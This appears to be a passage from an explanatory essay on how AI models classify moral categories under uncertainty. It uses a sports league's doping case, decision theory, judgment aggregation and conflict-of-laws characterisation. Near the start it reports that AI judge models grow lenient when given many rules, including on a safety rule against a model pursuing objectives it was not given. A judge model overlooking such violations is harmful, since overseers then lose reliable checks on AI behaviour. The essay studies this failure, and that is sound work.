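The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of scenarios when given two rules and in 40–80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, judgments on 65–79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount when the judge saw the full list, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being warm or concise, but every judge also became more lenient about a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives it wasn't given.

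When the judges had to give an answer on each rule before judging the full list, their overall verdict almost always matched those answers. The surrounding rules must therefore have changed how the judges interpreted each one, rather than simply making them lose track of their answers.

Some of the increase in inconsistency may come from how it is measured. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it sees a rule alone, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% with two rules and 1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68% with 57. If that judge then correctly found no violation in the full list of 57, it would count as inconsistent in most scenarios. So the rise from two rules to 57 doesn't prove that judges become steadily more lenient about each rule as the list grows. The comparisons of individual rules are better evidence that the list affects how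 judges read each rule.

Greater leniency could also sometimes be an improvement. For example, a short factual answer may seem to break a rule about being creative until the judge sees another rule about being concise. Liao and colleagues point out that courts also read rules in light of the rules around them, but do so openly. The researchers had no answer key to show which of a judge's two verdicts was correct.

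The researchers tried several ways to reduce the inconsistency. Requiring an answer for every rule before the overall verdict reduced it in three judges but increased it in two others, including Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Training worked better. When they trained Google's Gemma-4-31B to make its verdicts on the full list match its verdicts on separate rules, inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the full list, and they want developers to choose deliberately between the two.

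Liao and colleagues also had a model rewrite the ruleset while the judge stayed the same. The two best versions made the judge consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent in about 4% of those where it had been consistent. Both versions specified which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. A league could similarly state whether its rule on banned substances still applies when a runner gained nothing.

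### From rules to value categories

In the judge-model studies, the judges disagreed about whether a response broke a rule. They were not asked whether an act was harmful, unfair or impure, so the studies give no direct evidence of conflicts between moral categories.

They are still relevant because the disagreements have the same form. The judges considered the same conduct and the same words but disagreed about what the words covered, much as Quintilian's accuser and accused did. Some of the disputed words, such as "fair treatment" and "cruelty", are moral terms. A league whose rulebook forbids "unfair conduct" has also turned a question about a value category into one about a rule, and its assistant will probably have the same trouble applying that rule as the judge models had.

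The comparison is weaker for purity. A rule's author can rewrite it, and everyone bound by the rule may have to accept the new wording. The league could define "impure" in its rulebook, but a member who felt that the runner had defiled the sport would have no reason to feel differently. Breaking a second rule also doesn't undo the breach of the first, but value categories can compete. Someone who becomes convinced that the doping was unfair may see less need to call it impure. A longer list of categories might therefore affect an assistant differently from a longer list of rules.

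In *MoVa*, considering all the categories together brought a model's labels closer to people's, but in Liao and colleagues' tests, considering all the rules together led judges to overlook violations that they would otherwise have reported. In both cases, the answer about one item depended on the other items in the list, which is reason enough to expect the same from an assistant classifying the runner's doping.

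The league can easily check this by asking its assistant whether the doping was impure, first as a single question and then in a list that includes fairness and disobedience. It could then repeat both versions with the report reworded to avoid "cheated" and "clean". If the assistant calls the doping impure in some of these trials and not in others, the committee shouldn't treat any single answer as a finding about the runner.

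## Can an AI decide without settling the category?

If the assistant calls the runner's doping impure in one trial and merely unfair in the next, the committee would do well to look for a decision that doesn't depend on the label. People make such decisions all the time. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, asks for good judgement "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which the company says that people can try to be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions, and hopes that Claude can too.

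This is sensible, but it doesn't give the assistant a procedure. The assistant could check whether the possible classifications of the act would lead to different responses. If they would, it could give each classification a probability and average over them, or keep several classifications and use each for the questions it suits.

### When every reading recommends the same response

The check takes little effort. The assistant lists the readings that committee members actually hold, works out the best response under each as if it were the only one, and compares the results. If the responses match, the committee can act without settling the category.

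Suppose another runner takes a strong stimulant and wins a race with it. Committee members who think of doping as unfair want a season ban because rivals lost places, and those who think of it as defilement want the same ban because of what the winner swallowed. The committee can impose the ban without settling which category applies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The league could do the same by recording only that the winner knowingly took a listed drug and gained from it. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep a society stable and let people with different outlooks show each other respect.

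*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using the idea to guide AI models. Developers would ask people which principles they favour, then show them cases that involve several of those principles. Where people who favoured different principles chose the same answer, the model could rely on that answer in future.

However, the reason for a decision affects more than the verdict. Members who agree on the stimulant user's ban may disagree about what should happen when it ends. Someone concerned with advantage would want the race result corrected and might then consider the matter closed, while someone concerned with defilement might want a clean drug test before the runner returns. They could also disagree about the next case. If a third runner swallows the same stimulant in a contaminated supplement and wins, the earlier decision doesn't show whether ignorance is an excuse, because the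 committee never said what the ban was for. American courts have the same problem with plurality decisions, in which most of the judges agree on who wins but no majority agrees on why.

One side's view may also disappear from the record. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate, and that an AI system shouldn't smooth them over. An assistant could meet this objection without choosing a category by writing that the committee agreed on a ban for two different reasons, and that the agreement is a guide only to later cases in which both reasons apply.

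Agreement between readings also depends on how well the assistant can tell what each one recommends. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. It has time to save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another. A rule about helping anyone in immediate danger favours the patient. Counting lives favours the insulin, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot can't work out in time whether it will. Szabo and Modgil would have the robot give the life-counting theory less credence, meaning less weight in the decision, when it evaluates the insulin room.

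Adjustments of this kind can provably violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks above another should also rank above it overall. Suppose an offence can be read as a matter of fairness or of purity, and a suspension ranks above a fine on both readings. The suspension is worth 2 and the fine 1 on the fairness reading, and they are worth 10 and 9 on the purity reading. The assistant gives the two readings equal credence when it scores the fine. But it isn't sure how purity-minded members would take a suspension, so it cuts purity's credence to 0.1 when it scores the suspension. The fine then gets the higher overall score, even though it ranks lower on both readings.

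- Fine: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5
- Suspension: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

The fine wins even though the suspension ranks higher under both readings. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data.

For the league, it looks more like a reason to separate doubt about whether purity is the right reading, which belongs in its probability, from doubt about what purity recommends, which belongs in the option's value. If the assistant lowered purity's value for the suspension from 10 to 7 because of the second doubt, the fine would still win, by 5 to 4.5. But the fine would now rank higher under purity, so the readings would no longer agree.

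### Averaging over the readings

The runner's own case fails the check, because the narrow reading of fairness recommends a warning and purity recommends a season ban. Suppose the assistant gives fairness a probability of 0.6 and purity 0.4, and considers a third response, a provisional suspension until the committee has held a hearing. It scores each response under each reading, multiplies by the probabilities and adds up:

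expected value = 0.6 × value if fairness is right + 0.4 × value if purity is right

| Response | If fairness is right | If purity is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Season ban | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| Provisional suspension with a hearing | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

The values are invented, but the pattern is common. A season ban would be seriously unjust if the runner did little wrong, and a warning would trivialize the act if it was a real defilement. The provisional suspension is tolerable on both readings, though each reading has a better response.

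Averaging across the categories favours the suspension, whereas an assistant that treated the more likely category as certain would look only at the fairness column and recommend the warning. The suspension is best for any probability of fairness between about 0.19 and 0.78. Below that range the season ban is best, and above it the warning is. Members who put the probability at 0.4 and 0.7 can therefore support the same response, and the assistant doesn't need a precise figure.

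Researchers have begun to offer AI systems several rules of this kind. *MET* (2026) has a language model choose the grounds for its reasoning before it judges a situation. Under moral uncertainty, its prompt lets the model commit to one framework, compare several without reducing them to a single measure, follow the most probable answer, maximize expected value or use maximin. The prompt describes maximin as choosing whatever leads to the least harmful outcome, but it usually means choosing the option whose worst result is best. For the runner, that is the suspension, whose worst value is 4, compared with −10 for the warning and −20 for the ban. Following the most probable answer leads to the warning instead, so a model that chooses its own rule may in effect be choosing the penalty.

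*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a method that lets the people affected rank moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, and plans whole sequences of actions instead of single choices. If the league ranked fairness strictly above purity, purity would only decide between equally fair responses, so the method would choose the warning. Planning in sequence suits the provisional suspension because much of the suspension's value lies in what the committee can still do after the hearing.

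### The pull of the likeliest category

People often treat the most likely category as settled even when they know it may be wrong. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported this in 1994, and later experiments gave similar results. In one experiment, participants read about a stranger at a house who was probably an estate agent but might have been a cable repairman or a burglar, depending on the story. They then estimated how likely he was to pay attention to how sturdy the doors were. A burglar would care about this more than a repairman would, but in most versions of the experiment the alternative made no difference to the estimates, because participants reasoned only about estate agents. According to *Category-based predictions* (1996), participants used a single category even when the experimenters emphasized the uncertainty.

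In such experiments, the evidence that people had ignored a category was that it had no effect on their answers. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a method in which each answer shows whether the person used one category or several. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, used it with pictures that four children had supposedly drawn. Participants predicted the colour of a new square. One child had drawn most of the squares and slightly favoured one colour. A second child had also drawn some squares, and counting that child's drawings as well made a different colour more likely. Participants put the probability that the first child had drawn the new square at about 70%, yet only 34% of their predictions took the second child into account.

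When participants first wrote down a probability for every child, the figure rose to 69%. Telling them the probabilities didn't help. In a further experiment, the researchers offered several explanations of how to make the prediction, and fewer than half the responses chose the correct one. About a quarter of participants consistently used more than one category. Murphy and colleagues think that writing the probabilities down helps because it keeps the second category in mind, though people may not understand why it matters.

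Choosing an action seems to make people consider more possibilities, sometimes when they shouldn't. In *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014), participants chose which book to bring to a meeting with a student who was probably studying science but might be studying business. One book was best for science students, another for business students, and a third was a compromise, fairly useful to both. When the student's subject was really in doubt, the compromise was the best choice, and participants chose it 70.4% of the time. When the likelier subject was 90–95% certain, the compromise was a mistake, but participants still chose it 33.5% of the time.

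The league could make the same mistake with the provisional suspension. If the probability of fairness were 0.95, the warning would be worth 9 and the suspension only 5.9. An assistant that recommends a hearing whenever members disagree would be acting out of habit instead of calculating which option is worth more.

Language models may have the opposite habit. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on choices between transplant patients, and included the option of flipping a coin. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models rarely did. Those were 2025 models, and a coin flip isn't the same as a compromise. Still, the committee can take an easy precaution from the experiments with drawings and have the assistant write down a probability for each reading, and a value for each response under each reading, before it recommends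 anything.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the committee could learn for certain which reading is right, perhaps because the league's founders recorded their reason for the ban and the members agree to be bound by that reason. It would then give a warning under the fairness reading or a season ban under the purity reading, with a value of 10 either way. Without knowing which reading is right, the best it can do is 5.2, so certainty is worth 4.8.

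Most inquiries are less reliable than that. Suppose the founders' papers are patchy, and searching them would identify the right reading four times in five. If the search supported fairness, the probability of fairness would rise from 0.6 to 0.86 and the warning would become the best response. If it supported purity, the probability of fairness would fall to 0.27 and the suspension would still be best. The expected value with the search is 6.0, so the search adds 0.8, a sixth of what certainty would add. A search that was right only seven times in ten would add nothing, because the suspension would remain at least as good whichever reading the search supported. Before delaying a case to investigate, an assistant should therefore ask whether any likely answer would change its recommendation.

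How well AI systems judge this is less clear. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found few studies that tested whether models can identify when a moral verdict requires more information. It warns that a model which always gives a verdict could score well on standard tests and still fail in real decisions.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing conclusions in a simple game. Each of four buttons showed red or green. One showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and players tried buttons for up to 15 rounds before naming the biased one. Letting models reason at length reduced their losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people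 at choosing which buttons to try. The game has no moral content, and the models, which included GPT-5 mini, are well behind today's. Still, the result suggests the committee should look at the questions its assistant asks as well as its answer.

### Keeping several classifications

The committee could also use different classifications for different decisions, such as whether to correct a result and whether to introduce drug testing.

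In *A Probabilistic Model of Cross-Categorization* (2011), Shafto, Kemp and colleagues developed an algorithm called CrossCat that finds several ways to group the same data. People do this easily with foods, sorting them by nutritional content or by the occasions on which they eat them. For a computer the problem is circular, because grouping the objects requires identifying which features matter, but working out which features belong together requires having already grouped the objects.

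The table shows an invented record of four incidents in the league.

| Incident | Changed the result | Rival complained | Substance in the body | Members wanted testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bribed timekeeper | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strong stimulant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The runner's useless dose | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two features set the runner apart from everyone else. The last two put the runner with the stimulant user. CrossCat handles this by dividing the features into systems and then grouping the objects separately within each system. It scores a complete arrangement as follows:

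P(arrangement | data) ∝ P(division of features) × ∏ₖ [P(groupingₖ) × P(data on the features in system k | groupingₖ)]

The first two kinds of term are higher for arrangements with few systems and few groups. Each new object joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, and has a small chance of starting a new one. The last term is high when the objects in a group have similar features. The algorithm starts from a random arrangement, repeatedly updates the placement of one feature or object, and tends to reach high-scoring arrangements. It works out the systems and the groups together. Shafto and colleagues found that this matched people's sorting better than models that fixed either the features or the groups first.

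Four incidents are too few for CrossCat to give a confident result, but a longer record with the same pattern would probably produce two systems of categories. The league could use the first to decide whether a result needs correcting. In that system, the runner's case would have little in common with the short cut. The league could use the second to decide whether drug testing would catch such offences, and there the useless dose is as relevant as the stimulant. Members could answer both questions without agreeing on what kind of wrong doping is.

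Keeping several classifications removes some questions from the dispute, but to set the penalty the committee still has to combine the readings or choose between them. CrossCat groups incidents by their recorded features and contains no information about which features make an act wrong. If the league never recorded what went into runners' bodies, CrossCat wouldn't produce the second system at all.

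### What the probabilities mean

Averaging across readings is easiest to defend when one of them is correct and the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant might then assign a probability of 0.6 to one reading of what the league's founders meant by the ban. But if members use different classification schemes, and a scheme can be correct only relative to a purpose, there may be no fact for the assistant to assign a probability to.

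The figure of 0.6 could instead stand for the share of members who favour the fairness reading. Szabo and Modgil use credences this way, to represent the proportion of people who support each theory. The arithmetic stays the same, but the 5.2 is now a compromise between two groups rather than a bet on which is right. The 4.8 for learning the truth also disappears, because a recount of the members might change the shares but couldn't show which group's values were correct. Probability can't settle whether a larger group should have more influence, since that is a question about authority.

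Someone might also use 0.6 for the degree to which the doping is unfair, as in the model of weights and memberships. Degrees needn't add up to 1, since an official could rate the doping 0.9 for unfairness and 0.9 for impurity without contradiction. It would be a mistake to put such ratings into the table as probabilities, so the assistant should say what its figures measure. This is less urgent in the runner's case, because the suspension is the best choice over a wide range of values.

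### Readings with no common unit

The table also assumes that a point of fairness is worth the same as a point of purity. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the standard philosophical treatment of the subject, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should maximize expected value if the theories measure how much better one option is than another in a shared unit. If a theory only ranks the options, or uses its own unit, they argue that people need something closer to voting.

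Suppose each reading of the runner's case gives only a ranking, and the assistant uses the Borda rule, which awards 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. With the same probabilities, the warning scores 1.2, the suspension 1.0 and the season ban 0.8. The warning now wins because the rankings don't show that the suspension is a close second under fairness and that the warning is very bad under purity.

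*Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of the book, recommends variance voting for theories that measure the gaps between options but share no unit. The assistant would rescale each reading's values until both were equally spread out, so that neither gained influence just by using bigger numbers. With the three original responses, this makes each point of purity count for about 1.6 points of fairness, and the suspension still wins. It wins whenever a point of purity is worth between about 0.43 and 6.5 points of fairness, so the committee could disagree a good deal about this ratio without changing the result.

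Variance voting has a weakness if the assistant measures the spread only over the proposed responses. Suppose somebody adds a lifetime ban, which has a value of −150 under fairness and 10 under purity. Nobody intends to choose it, but it widens the spread of the fairness values so much that, after rescaling, each point of purity counts for about 8 points of fairness. The season ban then beats the provisional suspension. A member who wanted the season ban could get it by proposing something worse. Measuring the spread over a fixed list of responses would prevent this, but the league would have to agree on the list.

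In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a broader problem for methods that avoid comparing values across theories. Over a series of choices, someone who always follows the theory they find most credible can end up with a worse outcome, according to every theory they find at all credible, than if they had made the opposite choices. Gustafsson extends the objection to the Borda rule, variance normalization and choosing the option most likely to be right.

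Suppose an assistant handles three incidents and finds three readings equally likely. In each incident, one response is a point better than the alternative on two readings but three points worse on the third, and the third reading is a different one each time. The assistant picks the response that is probably right in each case. On every reading, it gains a point twice and loses three points once, so it ends up a point worse off than if it had chosen the alternatives. A committee that judges each case separately might never notice this. It would probably be safer using rough, openly stated comparisons between the readings than a method that supposedly needs none.

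### Counting one feature twice

Averaging assumes that exactly one of the two categories, fairness or purity, is right. An assistant that thinks an act may belong to several categories might prefer to add up their scores, but categories overlap. Suppose that breaking the ban adds 4 points for unfairness, because the other runners put up with the ban, and 4 points for disobedience, because the league had the right to impose it. The total is 8, even though the runner broke only one ban, once. If a member also counted the act as disloyalty to the club, the total could rise to 12. Splitting one category into two could therefore make an act look worse even though no one had learned anything new about it.

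One remedy is to score features before categories, so that the AI counts the broken ban only once. *Learning Cross-cutting Systems of Categories*, an early paper on the CrossCat algorithm, describes a similar restriction, in which each system of categories accounts for its own separate set of features.

The restriction can be too strict for moral questions, because one feature sometimes justifies two complaints. When Demosthenes prosecuted Meidias, the same blow had injured a man and offended against a festival. If the victim had forgiven the blow, the city could still have complained about the festival, so there were two wrongs. In the runner's case, the committee can ask whether the league would still object to the disobedience if every rival said that the broken ban didn't bother them. If it would, the assistant can count both complaints. Otherwise, it should count the broken ban once.

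## Whose classification should count?

Averaging over the readings helps only if the committee accepts the numbers that go into the average. If it doesn't, and the penalty depends on the category, one classification has to prevail. The officials could vote, the league could decide in advance whose categories govern, or the assistant could lay out the choice and ask.

### A suspension without a reason

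Suppose the league's rule is to suspend a runner if and only if the runner has breached fairness or purity. Three officials hear the doping case. Amir finds a breach of fairness, because the other runners kept to the ban, but no breach of purity. Beth finds a breach of purity but not of fairness. Carl thinks the dose was useless and finds no breach of either.

| Official | Breach of fairness? | Breach of purity? | Suspend? |
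|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each official has applied the rule correctly. Yet the committee has voted two to one against each of the two possible grounds for a suspension, and then two to one to suspend. If the runner asked what the suspension was for, no answer would have majority support.

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the standard example, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. Each condition has majority support, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. The league's case is the reverse,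 with "or" in the rule instead of "and".

A committee can even agree unanimously on a result while a majority rejects each reason for it. If the league's rule also covered disloyalty, and Carl saw only a breach of loyalty, all three officials would want a suspension, but each of the three grounds would lose by two votes to one.

Majority voting isn't the only method with this flaw. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining judgements can meet all of the following conditions:

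- it works for any combination of views, provided each person's own views are rational;
- it treats all the people alike;
- it treats all the propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer;
- its results are complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

In the case of three officials, exactly one accepts "the doping was unfair", exactly one accepts "the doping was impure", and exactly one accepts "the league should not suspend the runner". A method that treats all officials alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the committee finds a breach of fairness but refuses the suspension that its own rule requires. If it rejects them, the committee suspends a runner whom it has cleared of both breaches.

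To escape the result, the league has to give up one of the conditions. It could rely on discussion to bring the officials' views closer together. Majority voting gives consistent answers for an odd number of officials if they can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. Amir, Beth and Carl can't line up this way. If Beth persuaded Carl that the doping was impure, they could, and the committee would suspend the runner for a breach of purity. But discussion might not end that way.

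The league could also let its chair decide whenever the votes conflict, which gives one official more power than the rest. Or it could require more than a bare majority. With k questions, the findings can't contradict each other if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. The league has three questions, so each finding would need more than two thirds of the officials, which means seven out of nine, or all three of Amir, Beth and Carl. These three are not unanimous on any question, so they would make no findings and the runner's case would stay undecided.

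The remaining practical option is to vote on some questions and deduce the answers to the rest. A vote on the grounds clears the runner, while a vote on the penalty alone suspends the runner. For a punishment, voting on the grounds seems better, because the runner can contest a stated ground and the committee can apply it to the next case. Someone who is surer that the runner deserves a suspension than of any label for the offence will prefer to vote on the penalty, and can point out that two of the three officials believe there was a breach. List and Pettit accept that people disagree about which propositions should count as premises, and that no independent criterion settles the disagreement.

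The league should at least pick the procedure before it hears the case, because once it knows the officials' views, choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the penalty. An assistant that collects the votes can count them both ways and warn the committee if the results differ.

### How a majority can label a wrong "not moral"

Developers face the same problem when they combine annotators' labels. Suppose five people read a post about the runner. Two mark it only as a breach of fairness, two only as a breach of purity, and one marks nothing. Each label has two of five votes, so a majority vote removes both. The post enters the training data as "not moral", although four of the five readers thought it described a wrong. With five categories, all five readers could see a wrong and each label could still get only one vote.

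A classifier trained on such data would learn to overlook acts that people condemn for different reasons. The developer can avoid this by asking whether the post describes a wrong before asking which kind, and by recording all the votes instead of only the winning category.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful vote to sort texts into several schemes of values. Each scheme branches from broad values into narrower ones, and a panel of seven language models voted on the best category at each branching point. A category won if at least five models picked it or if it led by at least two votes. A text could therefore get a label that most of the panel had not chosen, for example after a 3–1–1–1–1 split.

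If no category won, the models voted again with "neutral" as an extra option, and a neutral majority ended the sorting of that text. Cases still unresolved went to a human. A post that split the panel three to three between fairness and purity would go to the second round, where a "neutral" vote wouldn't show whether the post expressed no value or the model couldn't choose.

### Sorting a whole season

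A league might instead classify all the season's incidents together. In the example below, three officials of another league put each of four incidents in exactly one category.

| Incident | Dina | Emil | Farah | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a relay on purpose | Disloyal | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Taking a useless banned dose | Impure | Disloyal | Impure | Impure |
| Leaking the course to one club | Unfair | Unfair | Disloyal | Unfair |
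| Defacing the runners' memorial | Impure | Impure | Impure | Impure |

Every official thinks that one incident this season was disloyal, but each has a different incident in mind, so no incident has a majority who consider it disloyal.

Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, prove that a better way of counting votes can't fix this. In their setting, people sort objects into three or more categories, there are at least as many objects as categories, and every classification, including the group's, must put at least one object in each category. If everyone puts an object in the same category, the group must too, and the group's classification of an object may depend only on how people classified that object. The only methods that satisfy both of these conditions always copy one fixed person's classification. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, in *Classification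 aggregation without unanimity*, reach nearly the same result after replacing the first condition with a different one.

The theorem doesn't cover a single act such as the runner's, and it depends on the ban on empty categories, so it is less of a problem for the league than it sounds. In Maniquet and Mongin's example, astronomers sorting a large set of distant objects into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and other types can expect to find some of each. A league has no such reason to expect a disloyal act every season. If it allows the loyalty column to stay empty, it can keep voting on each incident separately, provided it has a rule for ties. But it shouldn't treat an empty column as evidence that its officials saw no disloyalty.

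### The Maltese widow

Counting votes gives every official's categories equal authority, but courts often have to decide which system of categories applies. When a case has links to two countries, the judge must classify the question it raises, because the court's rules may apply one country's law to inheritance and the other's to marital property. Lawyers call this step characterisation, and it becomes difficult when the two countries classify the same claim differently.

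Allarousse (1991), in *A Comparative Approach to the Conflict of Characterization in Private International Law*, recounts the most famous example, an 1889 case from a court in Algiers. A couple married in Malta and lived there before moving to Algeria, where the husband bought land. After his death, his widow claimed a share of it. The court applied French rules, under which French law governed the inheritance of the land and the law of Malta, the couple's first home, governed their marital property. At that time, French law gave a surviving wife nothing as an heir.

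Maltese law gave the widow half of the couple's common property and a quarter of what her husband had left, known as the poor spouse's quarter. She would get the quarter if it was marital property, which Maltese law governed, but not if it was inheritance, which French law governed. The dispute didn't depend on any disagreement about the facts of the marriage, the land or the death. The court looked at how the Maltese code classified the quarter, treated it as marital property and decided for the widow.

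#### The court's own categories

The French jurist Étienne Bartin, who made the case famous, argued in 1897 that a court should nearly always classify by its own law. On this view, French law should settle what "inheritance" covers in a French rule. Bartin's followers add that the alternative is circular, since a court can't take its categories from Maltese law before it has decided that Maltese law applies.

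According to Allarousse, most courts around the world use their own categories. The results can be harsh. In *Ogden v. Ogden*, a Frenchman aged nineteen had married an Englishwoman in England without the parental consent that French law required. A French court annulled the marriage, and she married again. Her second husband then asked an English court to declare the new marriage void. The English judges classed the French requirement as a formality of the ceremony, which English law governed, and not as a limit on the young man's capacity to marry. Under that classification the first marriage was valid, so the woman was still the Frenchman's wife in England, though not in France.

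A court's own law can also lack a category that fits the case. French domestic law had no trusts, so a French judge faced with an American trust could find no French category for it.

#### The categories of the foreign law

Martin Wolff, a German jurist, held that each rule should keep the classification it has in its own legal system. On this view, a court that reclassifies a foreign rule isn't really applying foreign law. The Algiers decision followed this approach, which respects the people who made their arrangements under the foreign law.

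A German case of 1882 shows how accepting two conflicting classifications can go wrong. A creditor sued over a promissory note issued in Tennessee, and the debtor answered that the time limit for suing had passed. German law treated time limits as part of the substance of a debt, and Tennessee law governed the substance of this one. But American law treated time limits as procedure, which each court takes from its own law. The court accepted both classifications. It set aside the German limit because Tennessee law governed the substance, and the Tennessee limit because American law classified it as procedure. The claim went ahead with no time limit, although it was too late under both laws.

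#### Categories defined by function

Ernst Rabel, another German jurist, wanted courts to compare legal systems and build categories around what rules are for. On this approach, "inheritance" in a rule about which country's law applies would cover the rules that do a similar job in different countries, rather than follow the meaning in any one country's code.

Allarousse objects that this approach requires a judge to study the laws of countries unconnected to the case, and that comparison can reveal a difference without resolving it. A judge who learns that some countries class parental consent as a formality and others as a matter of capacity still doesn't know which classification to choose.

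The approach works better when a court has to apply one common rule across several countries. Von Hein (2018) describes *Mahnkopf*, a dispute that closely resembles the Maltese case. In Germany, if a spouse dies without a will, the law can add a quarter of the estate to the survivor's share to divide the gains made during the marriage. German lawyers had argued for decades about whether that quarter was marital property or inheritance. The Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what the rule mainly did and classed it as inheritance, because it set the survivor's share of the estate relative to the other heirs' shares.

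Lawyers still hotly debate which of the three methods to use, according to Berner's *Characterisation in context* (2025). The *Report of the Oxford Conference on "Characterisation in the Conflict of Laws"* summarises an argument by the legal scholar Martin Gebauer that the rival doctrines of the 1890s reflected ideological battles over the foundations of the field. If he was right, the choice of method was never neutral, and an AI developer shouldn't expect to find a neutral method to borrow.

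### What an assistant could borrow from the courts

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models to judges, since both interpret language and choose between courses of action in unforeseen cases. The comparison is useful here, but a judge's court has its own law, and an AI system's nearest equivalent is whatever scheme it absorbed in training. Using that scheme would repeat the weakest feature of Bartin's approach, its isolation, without the justification that the French court was at least interpreting rules written by French lawmakers. No league member wrote the model's scheme or can read it, and the model's labels may change with the wording of the question, as judge models' labels do.

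The league's rulebook is something like a court's own law for the assistant. The league wrote it, the members accepted it when they joined, and they can amend it. So its categories should come first when they cover the case.

They often won't quite cover it, and a later German decision helps here. A court in Berlin had to classify a Belgian rule against contracts between spouses, and German law had no counterpart to that rule. Germany's highest court at the time held that the categories came from German law, but that judges should first work out the foreign rule's purpose and effect from the standpoint of the foreign law, and then fit the rule into one of those categories.

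An assistant could treat the purity complaint in the same way. Suppose the rulebook mentions unfair conduct and "conduct that damages trust in the league", but not purity. The assistant would ask the members who talk about defilement what they want a rule against it to do. Some may want spectators to be able to believe that every runner is clean, and their complaint fits the clause about trust. Others may care about the runner's body whether or not anyone finds out about the dose. Their complaint fits nothing in the rulebook, and the assistant should say so instead of forcing it under "unfair conduct". The members can then propose a new rule.

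Even if an AI used Rabel's method to compare moral traditions, the league would still have to choose a classification, because some traditions class doping as defilement and others as unfair advantage. The method is attractive for an AI because a model can compare a hundred traditions faster than any judge could compare legal codes, but speed answers only half of Allarousse's objection.

The Tennessee note illustrates a risk for assistants that respect everybody's labels at once. Suppose a runner who has doped enters a race hosted by another club. The clubs have agreed that the host handles unfairness and the runner's home club handles impurity. The host's assistant leaves the penalty to the home club because the host classes doping as impurity, but the home club classes it as unfairness and leaves it to the host. The runner goes unpunished, even though both clubs punish doping. An assistant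 that reaches a result neither club would accept under its own scheme should treat that as a sign of error and refer the case to both clubs.

### Asking, and saying what was assumed

In 2024 the AI researcher Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of "pluralistic alignment", or ways a model can serve people whose values differ. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

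An Overton-style assistant would describe the case for giving the runner a warning and the case for a suspension. A steerable one would adopt the reading of fairness that the league chose. If 60% of the league's members favoured the narrow reading, a distributional one would propose a warning about 60% of the time and a suspension the rest of the time. That would be a good way to simulate a survey of the members but a bad way to set a penalty, because two runners who had done the same thing could get different punishments by chance.

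Later researchers have mostly tried to make steering more precise. Kim and colleagues mention work from 2025 in which Sorensen and others profiled the values of whole populations. Their own system draws a profile of a person's or group's values from text, then steers a model to express each value at a chosen strength. In their notation, a response y to a question x succeeds if

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ

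for every requested value aᵢ, where λᵢ is the requested strength and I measures the strength that the response expresses. The approach has some practical success. With a profile to guide it, the model Phi-4 predicted people's survey answers correctly 57.4% of the time when the researchers grouped people by religion, up from 44.5%.

Measuring how strongly a text supports or opposes a value was difficult. When Kim and colleagues asked several models to score texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed on 48% of the items about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%.

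Steering of this kind changes how much a moral category counts more than it changes what belongs in it, much like Over and Greenberg's model of individual moral judgements. If the league asked for purity at strength 8 and fairness at strength 3, the system's definition of impurity would still come from labelled texts, which the panel of models had sorted in one way for everybody. To respect disagreement about that definition, the developers would have to let users change what belongs in a category as well as how much it matters.

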